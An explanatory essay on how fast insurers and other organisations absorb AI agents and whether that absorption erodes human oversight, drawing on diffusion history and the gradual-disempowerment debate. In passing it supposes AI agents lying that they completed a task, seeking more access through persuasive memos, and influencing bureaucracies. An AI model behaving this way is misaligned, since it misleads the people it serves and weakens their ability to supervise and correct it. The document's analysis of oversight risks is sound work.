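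A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can type in the question, whereas a hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a vendor, hire technicians and train its doctors. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also points to the social network X, whose chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

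The figure for doctors warrants some caution, because the American Medical Association's survey found that far fewer doctors ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys probably count different things. A doctor who checks a drug interaction with AI has used it in a clinical decision, but may have given it very little influence over the outcome.

The project's better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI accounts for only a small share of working hours is that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. Its example is the US tariffs of April 2025. Some reporters suspected that an official had taken the odd tariff formula from a chatbot, because it matched what several popular models recommended. The government denied this. If the reporters were right, a single chatbot session helped to set US trade policy towards dozens of countries, yet it would barely show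 up in a survey of working hours.

The AI Futures Project's argument also depends much less than Patel's on how the average firm behaves, and rests mainly on AI developers, governments and the military. AI developers face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so little stops them from using their latest models at once. Surveys of Anthropic's staff fit this. According to the *Timelines Update*, their estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, thought the true figure for early-to-mid 2026 was nearer 2. By November 2026 the project was forecasting that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen in 2027.

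Patel finds this route implausible. He doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability, so he expects rapid spread only after a breakthrough in learning. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could make that breakthrough inside a few companies that have almost nothing to absorb. It adds that superintelligent AI could then help its developers overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In that case, humans could no longer be sure of keeping even the decisions in the right-hand column of the table. The claim depends on self-improvement working, but a much weaker agent could already write a persuasive memo asking for more access.

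The project's leaders have also accepted part of the opposing view. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, three of them agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that diffusion would remain fairly gradual until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top human experts. Until then, industries would hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. A slow handover is compatible with the figures for doctors and lawyers if people start consulting AI long before their employers hand tasks over to it.

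### How far an agent resembles an employee

The comparison with an employee is weakest on vetting. An interviewer can infer a lot from a few questions because human abilities come in familiar combinations, and someone who can interpret a complicated policy can also copy down an address. In the joint essay's example, a human travel agent asked for a flight to Paris might book an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send you to London. An AI might get distracted by the booking website, fail to buy the ticket and then lie that it had. All the essay's contributors thought such failures might still occur in 2029. An insurer that has tested an AI agent on its hardest claims may therefore learn less than it expects about how the agent will handle easy ones. And when the vendor releases a new version, the insurer is in effect taking on a new worker, but its test results are for the old one.

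A new employee's mistakes also stay small for a while, because one person handles only a few cases a day. If a new claims handler misreads the flood exclusion in a policy, she might wrongly refuse two claims a day until a colleague notices. An agent with the same misunderstanding could apply it to 40,000 claims in the week after a storm.

The copies that make an agent so easy to hire make its errors harder to catch. Suppose two people would each misjudge 10% of difficult claims, and one checks the other's decisions. If their errors are unrelated, both get the same claim wrong only 1% of the time. More generally, the chance that both are wrong is

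0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two copies of the same agent might have a correlation of 0.8, and then both would be wrong on 8.2% of claims. The second check would catch fewer than one error in five. Human colleagues who learned from the same manual share some mistakes too, and shared mistakes have one advantage, which is that the insurer can correct them in every copy at once. But first somebody has to notice.

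The same problem concentrates power across an economy. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies each running a million copies of their best one to three AIs. He said that, in effect, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

The risk of losing her job or going to prison also helps deter a claims handler from approving fraudulent claims. An insurer already answers for much of what its staff do, so using an agent might not change its liability much, but the insurer can't rely on an agent fearing dismissal. Even skilled immigrants need permission to work, and an American H-1B visa effectively ties its holder to one employer for a time, according to *Measuring Benefits of High Skilled Immigration* (Conversable Economist blog, 2025). Governments could put similar conditions on agents, and these would apply however quickly an agent learned the job.

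Employers usually handle uncertainty about new staff with a probation period, and an insurer could do the same for an agent by capping the claims it may settle and checking each one. If the agent passes, the insurer gains as many trusted handlers as it is willing to pay for, rather than the one it gains when a person passes. The agent's influence can then grow from a few small claims to most of the department's work as soon as someone raises the cap.

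## The view that successful absorption is itself how people lose control

An insurer that raises its agent's cap after a successful probation is acting carefully. Some researchers think that if thousands of organisations make careful decisions like this, people could lose control of their own societies.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and never seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment. On this view, slow absorption would only postpone the loss, because the outcome depends on how much people eventually hand over to AI.

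### Why institutions need people

People control large institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have implicit control, because institutions have always depended on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers, so both have a reason to keep people fairly healthy, educated and cooperative.

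David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

Duvenaud's historical example, taken from the researcher Allan Dafoe, is Prussia in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were beating older kinds of armies, and they needed soldiers with some education. Prussia's elites didn't want a more capable population, but military competition forced them to start schooling people. Duvenaud thinks the same pressure could run in reverse once machines can do the work and the fighting.

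### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

Competition starts the process. Duvenaud expects that once machines are clearly better at surgery, a hospital that lets a human operate will seem as irresponsible as one that lets a child do it. Human driving may come to seem irresponsible even sooner. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Anyone who insists on a human driver has to justify the extra injuries.

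A firm that refuses to delegate to AI may go out of business. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of firms that can use people, AI or both. In one version, firms reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. In the other, all-human and all-machine firms exist side by side until AI production becomes cheaper, and then the all-human firms disappear suddenly. Real industries may fit neither version. But if insurance resembled the second, an established insurer's reluctance to absorb agents would protect its staff only until an all-machine rival undercut it.

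Delegation then erodes what people know about the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this "capability debt", which a firm builds up when it maintains its visible output by weakening the skills, review capacity and apprenticeships that reliable work depends on. The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how fast skills decline, but an invented example shows how a firm could miss the decline. Suppose the insurer has 100 handlers who can judge a difficult claim, and 12% of them leave each year. New handlers used to learn on simple claims, such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles, but the agent now settles those, so nobody is trained to replace the people who leave. After five years 53 remain, and after ten years 28, even though the insurer has sacked no one and is settling claims faster than before.

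Skorburg expects most ways of making AI reliable to involve rebuilding human work around it, and worries more about this than about an AI rebellion. Much complementary investment is this kind of rebuilding. For example, the insurer might replace its handlers' rambling notes with coded fields that suit the agent. The agent would make fewer mistakes, but people would find the files harder to use.

Someone at the insurer can still switch the agent off in year ten. But if a handler takes four years to train, 28 people would have to do the work of 100 in the meantime, while also teaching the newcomers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of dependence from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic means of regaining influence. One insurer could recruit handlers from its competitors, but it would find none if every insurer had made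 the same choice.

### The economy and the state

Economists often object that people will always find work at some wage, because trade benefits both sides even when one is a weaker producer. Duvenaud accepts the principle but says that employing people also brings trouble and mistakes. Firms wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and he thinks the same could become true of adults.

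He expects the early years to be pleasant, since most goods and services would become much cheaper. But people who no longer work can't strike, and investors have less reason to fund their education. People would still be customers, but their spending would steer a shrinking part of an economy in which machines mostly trade with each other.

The state would change too, even if governments were slow to adopt AI themselves, because it would rely less on people's labour and taxes. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement had a way to make the government listen: they drove to the capital and honked for weeks. Duvenaud points out that people will lose that leverage once nobody drives a truck. Similarly, a general planning a coup today has to persuade a lot of soldiers, but with an army of robots would need only administrator access.

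Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. However, a state can remain decent even when it doesn't depend on its citizens. Duvenaud compares Saudi Arabia, whose oil-rich government gives a favoured class comfortable posts and very little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democracy committed itself to sharing the oil money. Norway's example is encouraging, but it also suggests that a country should have democratic institutions in place before its government stops needing its people.

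### Capacity to adopt and capacity to supervise

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, so applying their argument to absorptive capacity is an inference. An organisation can get better at absorbing agents while oversight of them weakens. Oversight here means the ability of people inside or outside the organisation to see what agents do, stop them and correct the result.

A firm can become better at adopting AI agents while becoming worse at supervising them, because the two capacities increasingly depend on different things. Much of the capacity to adopt lies in clean data, written rules and software connections, which remain when employees leave. The capacity to supervise depends on people who can recognise a suspicious claim. On Cohen and Levinthal's theory, an insurer that stops handling claims itself would gradually lose the ability to judge an agent that handles them. The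 insurer could then suffer what they call "lockout" in its own line of business, even though a survey of AI adoption would rank it among the leaders.

The insurer could keep its handlers in practice by reserving a tenth of claims for them. Suppose settling a claim costs £4 with the agent and £60 with a handler. The average cost would then be £9.60, 2.4 times that of a rival that reserves none. An insurer acting alone might not keep this up for long, but a regulator could remove the disadvantage by requiring every insurer to do the same.

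Supervisors may also need different skills from the people who once did the work. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. That is good news if the people in those roles can train their successors. The first supervisors have usually done the job themselves, so a firm may not find out whether their successors are adequately trained until the first supervisors retire.

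A second inference is that some organisational friction exists because the work needs people to take part. Suppose an insurance executive wants to refuse valid flood claims to improve the year's results. With human handlers, she needs dozens of people to cooperate, and some will object, stall or call a journalist. With an agent, she may need only one instruction. A consultant measuring friction would count both the handlers' reluctance and the contract's eight months with the lawyers as obstacles to efficiency, but removing handlers who might object harms the public much more than removing the wait for a signature.

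### Whether owners, voters and courts can keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, made the most detailed published case against the theory in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own the capital, that AI could invest it for them, and that governments could tax AIs' earnings. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and thinks this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than a future in which well-aligned AI leaves everyone powerless.

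In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that ownership works only while a state enforces it, and that income can flow in someone's name without their having any say over it. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name that he can't use, though earlier kings could use what its distant predecessors collected. Davidson asked why owners would depend on the state any more than they do now. Another reply was that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

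Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth. So the objection about owners is a good one against the claim that all humans will lose control, but a much weaker one against the claim that everyone except the owners will. If an agent wrongly refuses a family's flood claim, the family gains nothing from the insurer's shareholders still being in charge. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly feared that people would hand their decisions to tools from the same two AI companies and that the owners of those companies would gain influence.

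When critics of this view concede that owners may not keep people in control, they often appeal to voters, and then to culture. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares this to a shell game because the hard part of the problem keeps moving. He grants that each answer is reasonable alone, but says all of these safeguards weaken for the same reason. A shared cause would make them more likely to fail together. If three safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing, all three fail 0.8% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if a single cause makes them all fail.

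Courts may be a weaker safeguard than they seem, because judges depend on expert witnesses who have usually done the work in question. This is how judges can rule on surgery and bridge-building without being able to do either. If nobody settles claims by hand any more, a court may have to choose between the testimony of two AI agents. Shareholders have the same problem, because they rely on auditors.

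Another objection is that the theory assumes people will accept losing control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that its feedback loops only make things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke major conflict, perhaps before the technology itself arrives. History supports his expectation of conflict. Duvenaud cites the English monarchy, which once held nearly all the power and ended up as a figurehead. But as a commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out, Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully.

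Duvenaud expects unrest. He thinks millions of people with no jobs and plenty of free time would agitate so effectively that governments would restrict their freedoms to stay in control. Conflict would at least make the problem visible, although the side with the automated army might win.

### Whether aligned agents would strengthen people's influence

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. An agent that is wiser than its owner and faithful to the owner's interests could give that person more effective control, as a good lawyer does. Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope. He thinks a good future would probably leave most decisions to AI, provided people would approve if asked.

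He thinks good advice to each party may not be enough to coordinate them, because many people saw the danger before the First World War and their efforts to avert it helped to bring it on. He also worries that governments might keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow citizens only a restricted version, since few would tolerate an agent that is excellent at organising protests against them. Kulveit's *Shell Games and Flinches* makes the related point that a powerful agent will be built by a large company or state rather than an individual, and its builder will have shaped whose interests it serves. An insurer's agent can be perfectly aligned with the insurer and still be bad for a claimant.

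Davidson thinks people can deal with these problems as they appear, since gradual change gives them time to learn, but this works only if they notice the problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, and adds that no formal framework yet clearly defines the idea.

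### Early tests

Nobody has yet tested the full theory, which covers decades and whole societies, but research from 2026 bears on its first steps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, doesn't treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself. It proposes that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work departs from the values that people working alone would express, they may still win in the market. Important work could drift from human values even while a person was involved in all of it.

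Some findings count against this view. *Atria Dawn* (2026) examined who proposed and who selected each option in AI-assisted projects with 56 participants. Participants reported that AI made the final choice in only 6% to 9% of decisions, depending on the type of decision. They also said they could not have done 151 of the 455 completed tasks without AI, but that people chose the final goal in 144 of those 151. So people can depend heavily on AI and still set its goals, at least for a while and in a small group.

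However, choosing from a list gives people less control than it appears to. In 55% of decisions about methods, AI proposed the option and a person selected it. The figures don't measure whether that person could have recognised a bad proposal, and someone who couldn't have done the task alone may struggle to recognise one.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that if organisations make agents easier to deploy without also strengthening human authority over them, people will make fewer and fewer substantive interventions, and their approval will become a formality. Testing this would help to settle whether successful absorption makes people lose control. An insurer could give its reviewers a hundred claims each month with the agent's recommendation hidden. If their decisions on these claims get worse year after year while they keep approving the agent's recommendations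 at the same rate in their normal work, the insurer is losing the ability to supervise an agent that it has absorbed very well.

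## How long firms took to absorb earlier technologies

How soon an insurer could lose that ability depends partly on how quickly it adopts agents. Since the 1950s, economists have measured the spread of earlier technologies, and a type of seed was one of the first they studied.

### Hybrid corn

Seed producers make hybrid corn by crossing specially bred parent plants. It yielded about 15% to 20% more than the varieties American farmers grew before. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some areas took it up so much earlier and faster than others. He fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to data from 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

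P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling at which it levels off. The slope, b, sets how steeply the curve climbs, and a sets when the climb begins. Griliches counted an area as having started to adopt hybrids when they reached 10% of its corn acreage, which he took as a sign that good seed was on sale there.

Iowa went from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. On the fitted curves, Iowa took about four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and Tennessee took nearly twelve.

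Alabama reached 88% of its ceiling about 16 years after Iowa, mostly because it lacked suitable hybrids rather than because its farmers were slow to adopt them. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. About 12 of the 16 years had passed before Alabama reached the 10% mark.

Anyone who measured Alabama's delay in adopting hybrid corn from the year Iowa started would have mistaken a lack of suitable seed for slowness among farmers. Griliches called hybrid corn "a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop seed for each region. A general AI model may also need to be adapted to flood claims or injury claims before an insurer has anything worth adopting. Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor over the same question of whether slow adoption is due to the adopters or the lack of a suitable product.

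Once hybrid corn seed was available, profit explained much of the difference in how quickly farmers adopted it. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) pointed out that the same percentage gain is worth more on better land. A field that yielded 60 bushels an acre gained 9 to 12, while one that yielded 20 gained 3 or 4. A large gain is also easier to notice, so farmers needed less time to convince themselves. Almost none planted all their acreage with hybrids at first. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where the gain was often too small to cover the cost, use levelled off at 30% to 60%.

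Living standards did not help to explain the differences between states. This fits poorly with the theory of absorptive capacity, under which we would expect better-educated farmers to learn faster. However, Griliches warned that poor farmers mostly had poor corn land, so his data could hardly separate the effect of poverty from that of the land. A farmer also had few people to persuade and could try the seed on one field without reorganising the farm.

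### Twelve innovations in four industries

Mansfield, in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), studied how quickly larger firms in brewing, coal, steel and railways began using twelve important innovations. According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (2005), it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation, and in many cases longer.

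In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation that is more profitable, requires a smaller investment, and is already used by more competitors. Metcalfe reports that profitability and cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in adoption speed. A later version of the equation, in Mansfield (1965), *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, fitted the data almost perfectly, but it used six estimated parameters to describe twelve innovations, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

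That equation also allowed for differences between industries. It implied that an innovation with the same profitability and relative cost would have taken about 14 years less to spread through brewing than through the railways. Mansfield suggested that conservative managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway workers might have held the railways back, which is close to what researchers now call organisational friction.

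Firms took years to use an innovation fully after first adopting it. All the major railways had begun using diesel locomotives within about 15 years, but a typical railway needed another nine years to go from 10% diesels to 90%. Of the 30 railways in Mansfield's sample, six made the change in three or four years and three took at least 14. He expected railways that started late to convert faster, because they would know more about how well diesels worked. An insurer that starts using AI agents five years after its competitors might likewise extend the agents' powers quickly.

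The same study gives some evidence against treating absorptive capacity as a general trait of a firm. Large firms and firms that stood to gain more tended to adopt sooner, but firms that adopted one innovation early were often late to adopt another. Neither the age of a firm's managers nor its profits were consistently related to how fast it adopted. An insurer that was early to put its policies online may therefore be late to use agents. This is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's theory, which ties absorptive capacity to related knowledge, since knowing about diesel engines doesn't help much with signalling.

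Mansfield measured how much firms used a technology, not whether it took over decisions from people. Drivers still decided when to brake on a railway that had replaced all its steam locomotives.

### Arriving in a country and being used there

The longest lags come from comparisons between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries. It estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. A 2008 draft put the average at 47 years.

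We can't infer from either figure how long a British insurer will take to use an agent. Both count from the date of invention, when a technology is often too crude or expensive to be worth having, and both are averages across rich and poor countries. They also measure when a technology reached a country, which may be years before most firms there used it.

Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018), a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, distinguishes when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used. Technologies spread along much the same curve everywhere, but the curve is shifted right in countries where the technology arrived later and down in countries that use it less intensively, even long after its arrival. The average lag before arrival was 42 years, according to figures quoted in *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018), and non-Western countries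 used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over the two centuries studied, lags in rich and poor countries became more alike, while the difference in intensity grew.

*How do new technologies diffuse*, a newer working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, and also found that adoption lags had declined. It estimated the average lag at 41 years. The gap in intensity may now be closing too. *Average number of years to adopt selected technologies by year of invention* describes it as widening through much of the twentieth century and narrowing since.

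Intensity matters for agents because it can slow the growth of influence even if the lag is constant. The simple model in which influence follows capability after a delay needs one more term:

I(t) = m × C(t − L)

Here m is the intensity of use, between 0 and 1. Suppose two countries get the same agents two years after release, but insurers in one let them settle 80% of claims and insurers in the other only 20%. Each improvement in the agents adds four times as much influence in the first country, although the lag is the same in both. Influence can also grow even if the agents do not improve, because insurers can raise m.

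*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that a technology's spread does not follow the logistic curve that fitted Griliches's corn data when the measure includes how much people use the technology as well as how many have it. Countries also kept nearly the same rank from one technology to the next, unlike the railways Mansfield studied. A country's schools, courts and capital markets affect every technology it uses, so the stable ranking is some evidence that countries have a general capacity to absorb technology. But lagging countries caught up about three times as fast with technologies developed since 1925 as with older ones.

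### Why electric factories took forty years

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of what firms were doing during the delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, he compared computers with the electric motor.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned a long metal shaft that ran under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The engine and shaft had to run even when only one machine was in use. Because friction in the shafts and belts wasted power, owners packed machines close to the shaft and stacked them on several floors, even if half-finished goods then had to travel back and forth through the building.

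Some of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. This could save fuel and made the factory cleaner. But the motor turned the same shaft and the machines stayed where they were, so people worked the same way as before.

Manufacturers next gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This reduced the waste, and managers could shut down one group without stopping the others. Eventually manufacturers fitted a motor to each machine. Ceilings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so manufacturers could build light, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order the work required. Cranes could move overhead where belts had been. Most of the productivity gain came from these changes.

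Firms took decades to electrify their factories because an old factory that still made money was rarely worth knocking down. Growing industries could electrify sooner because they were already putting up new buildings. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new factories, and electricity had to become cheaper. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied just over half by the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster. David estimated that the spread of motors could account for about half of this acceleration.

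The history gives Narayanan and Kapoor good grounds for expecting productivity to lag. It gives less support to their view on control, because factories came to depend on electricity before the large productivity gains appeared. About half of the country's factory machinery already ran on electricity by the time economists could see those gains in national statistics.

An insurer can make the same mistake as the early adopters of electricity. If its AI agent settles a claim in two minutes but the payment waits for a weekly committee meeting, the customer will notice little difference. To gain more, the insurer has to redesign the process around the agent, most obviously by abolishing the committee. Changes that make an agent productive may therefore also give it authority.

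The insurer can reorganise a committee more easily than a factory owner could move a wall, and it doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out. But it may still have reason to wait if its claims system from 1998 works well enough and it has a ten-year contract with the company that maintains it.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how spending on this kind of redesign distorts productivity figures. Accountants record machines and buildings as investments but usually leave out clean data, new routines and retrained staff, although firms pay for these too and benefit from them for years.

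Suppose an insurer's claims department has 100 employees and produces £10 million of services a year. In the first year of its AI project, 20 of them stop handling claims to correct records and write down rules.

| | Before | During the project | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services that statisticians count | £10m | £8m | £10.5m |
| Clean records and written rules produced | £0 | £2m | £0 |
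| Measured productivity (before = 100) | 100 | 80 | 105 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% during the project, although the department is producing as much as before. The missing £2 million of output is the records and rules, which nobody counts. Afterwards, all 100 employees return to claims and produce £10.5 million. The extra £500,000 is the return on the £2 million asset, but official figures show the same number of people producing more, so they overstate the gain in efficiency. On a graph, the fall and later rise look roughly like a J.

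Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures implied, after allowing for hidden investments in computer hardware and software.

The weakness of this explanation is that failing and promising projects both begin with a loss. An executive who has wasted £2 million can claim that the insurer is at the bottom of the J-curve. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of project only by following firms long enough to see whether the gains arrive.

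In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in production in 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that they were rearranging production. Among factories that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew more strongly over time. This comparison leaves out factories that closed, so it makes adoption look less risky than it was.

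Older businesses suffered most of the early losses. About a third of the losses at older factories came from abandoning structured management practices, such as setting production targets and tracking whether staff meet them. A firm that stops tracking its production while it introduces AI is less likely to notice when the AI goes wrong. An economist might see the firm's poor productivity and be reassured that AI has had little effect so far, even though the risk is unusually high.

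The factories in the survey mostly used AI to predict, inspect or adjust things within a production process, and the survey didn't measure how much they let it decide. The stock market is a clearer case of machines taking over decisions.

### Automated trading

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in the stocks listed there fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. At the start of that period, much of the exchange's trading still went through people on its floor. The average time it took to complete a small order that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds over the same period. The SEC added that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were typically thought to account for more than half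 of all trading.

People at these firms write the programs and set their limits, but the programs choose the price, quantity and timing of each trade without human approval. This is a real transfer of authority, and it covered most of the market within about five years.

Much of the information a trading program needed, such as prices and orders, was already digital, so nobody had to inspect anything in person or interpret written notes. Firms could also measure the results almost immediately. They could shut down a program within hours if it lost money, or double its trading the next day if it made money.

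Waiting to automate was also expensive for share dealers. Suppose a human dealer is offering shares at $20.00 when news raises their value to $20.05. A computer can buy 1,000 of them before the dealer changes the price, and the dealer loses $50. If this happens 200 times a day, the dealer loses $10,000 a day. Over an eight-month committee review of an automated system, the dealer would lose well over $1 million.

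Rules that the SEC adopted in 2005 removed another obstacle. They generally stopped markets from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but protected only prices that a computer could trade on immediately, so other markets could bypass an offer from a slow human on the exchange floor. The rules were meant to improve competition between markets, but they also made it much harder for an exchange to keep people involved in trades.

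The change was quick only if measured from about 2005. The New York exchange had begun sending small orders to its floor electronically in 1976, and Toronto's exchange introduced computerised trading the following year. An observer in 2000 could have concluded that stock markets take several decades to absorb automation. Traders had spent much of that time digitising prices, orders and records, so little preparation remained when the rules and incentives changed. This is the sudden catch-up that the simple model produces when the lag shrinks.

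Overseers did not keep up with automated trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices, which were already falling, dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. A joint investigation by the SEC and the futures markets regulator found that one firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. As other computers traded the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall. Two years later, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders.

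### Which of these features AI agents share

Long historical lags are a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI agents in software development, AI research and computer security. An agent that writes software works in conditions fairly close to a trading program's, because its inputs are digital and tests show within minutes whether much of its code runs. A company that develops AI falls behind if competitors use agents for research and it does not. In computer security, a defender who waits for a manager's approval may be too late to stop an automated attack.

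An agent's mistakes are harder to spot in insurance than in trading, because customers often bear the losses that a trading firm would see in its own account. An agent that refuses too many claims reduces the insurer's costs in the same month, so its results look good immediately. These fast, measurable results could encourage the insurer to give the agent more authority without any better reason to trust it.

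Agents also share some features with hybrid seed. An insurer can try one on a few claims, as a farmer could sow one field, and a subscription costs little compared with a locomotive. Judging by Griliches's and Mansfield's evidence, the small trial and the low cost should both speed up adoption where the gain is large and obvious. The need to redesign work should slow it. A hospital that has to retrain its nurses, change its records and agree who is liable for mistakes is more like a factory converting to electricity than a farm trying new seed.

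Much of the business on the New York trading floor moved to electronic markets elsewhere, without all of the floor's human dealers having to learn to trust computers. An insurer run entirely by AI agents could similarly take customers from cautious rivals, and it would have no existing operations to rebuild.

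## How fast firms are taking up AI and AI agents

The US Census Bureau publishes a new figure on AI adoption every two weeks, from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey covers about 1.2 million employers, each asked once every 12 weeks. Economists measured the spread of earlier technologies such as hybrid corn and diesel locomotives mostly after the fact.

Between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% for those with four or fewer. Use rose over these months among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. In early May, AI use was about 40% in the information sector, which includes software companies, 34% in finance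 and insurance, and 14% in retail.

By early October, 24.6% of businesses were using AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026), a consultancy's transcription of U.S. Census Bureau data. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks down the autumn figures by firm size, averaging six surveys at a time. Use had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 33.5% among those with 100 to 249. It was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, which can start using AI without asking a procurement department, and slightly lower among those with five to 19.

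The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions". An insurer that used AI to write advertisements but not to handle claims should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and that the new wording raised it to about 18%. Joining the two series would make it look as if adoption had almost doubled within weeks.

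The second change came in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and add that this was the new name for AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

### Why surveys from the same months disagree

The Bureau asked businesses extra questions between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 replies. Only about one business in ten responded, so the results could be misleading if AI users were more or less likely than others to reply.

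They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. Weighting makes a large difference when big firms adopt first. Suppose there are ten insurers, nine with 10 employees each and one with 910, and only the largest uses AI. Then 10% of insurers use AI, or 91% when weighted by employees.

Among firms that used AI, 57% had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

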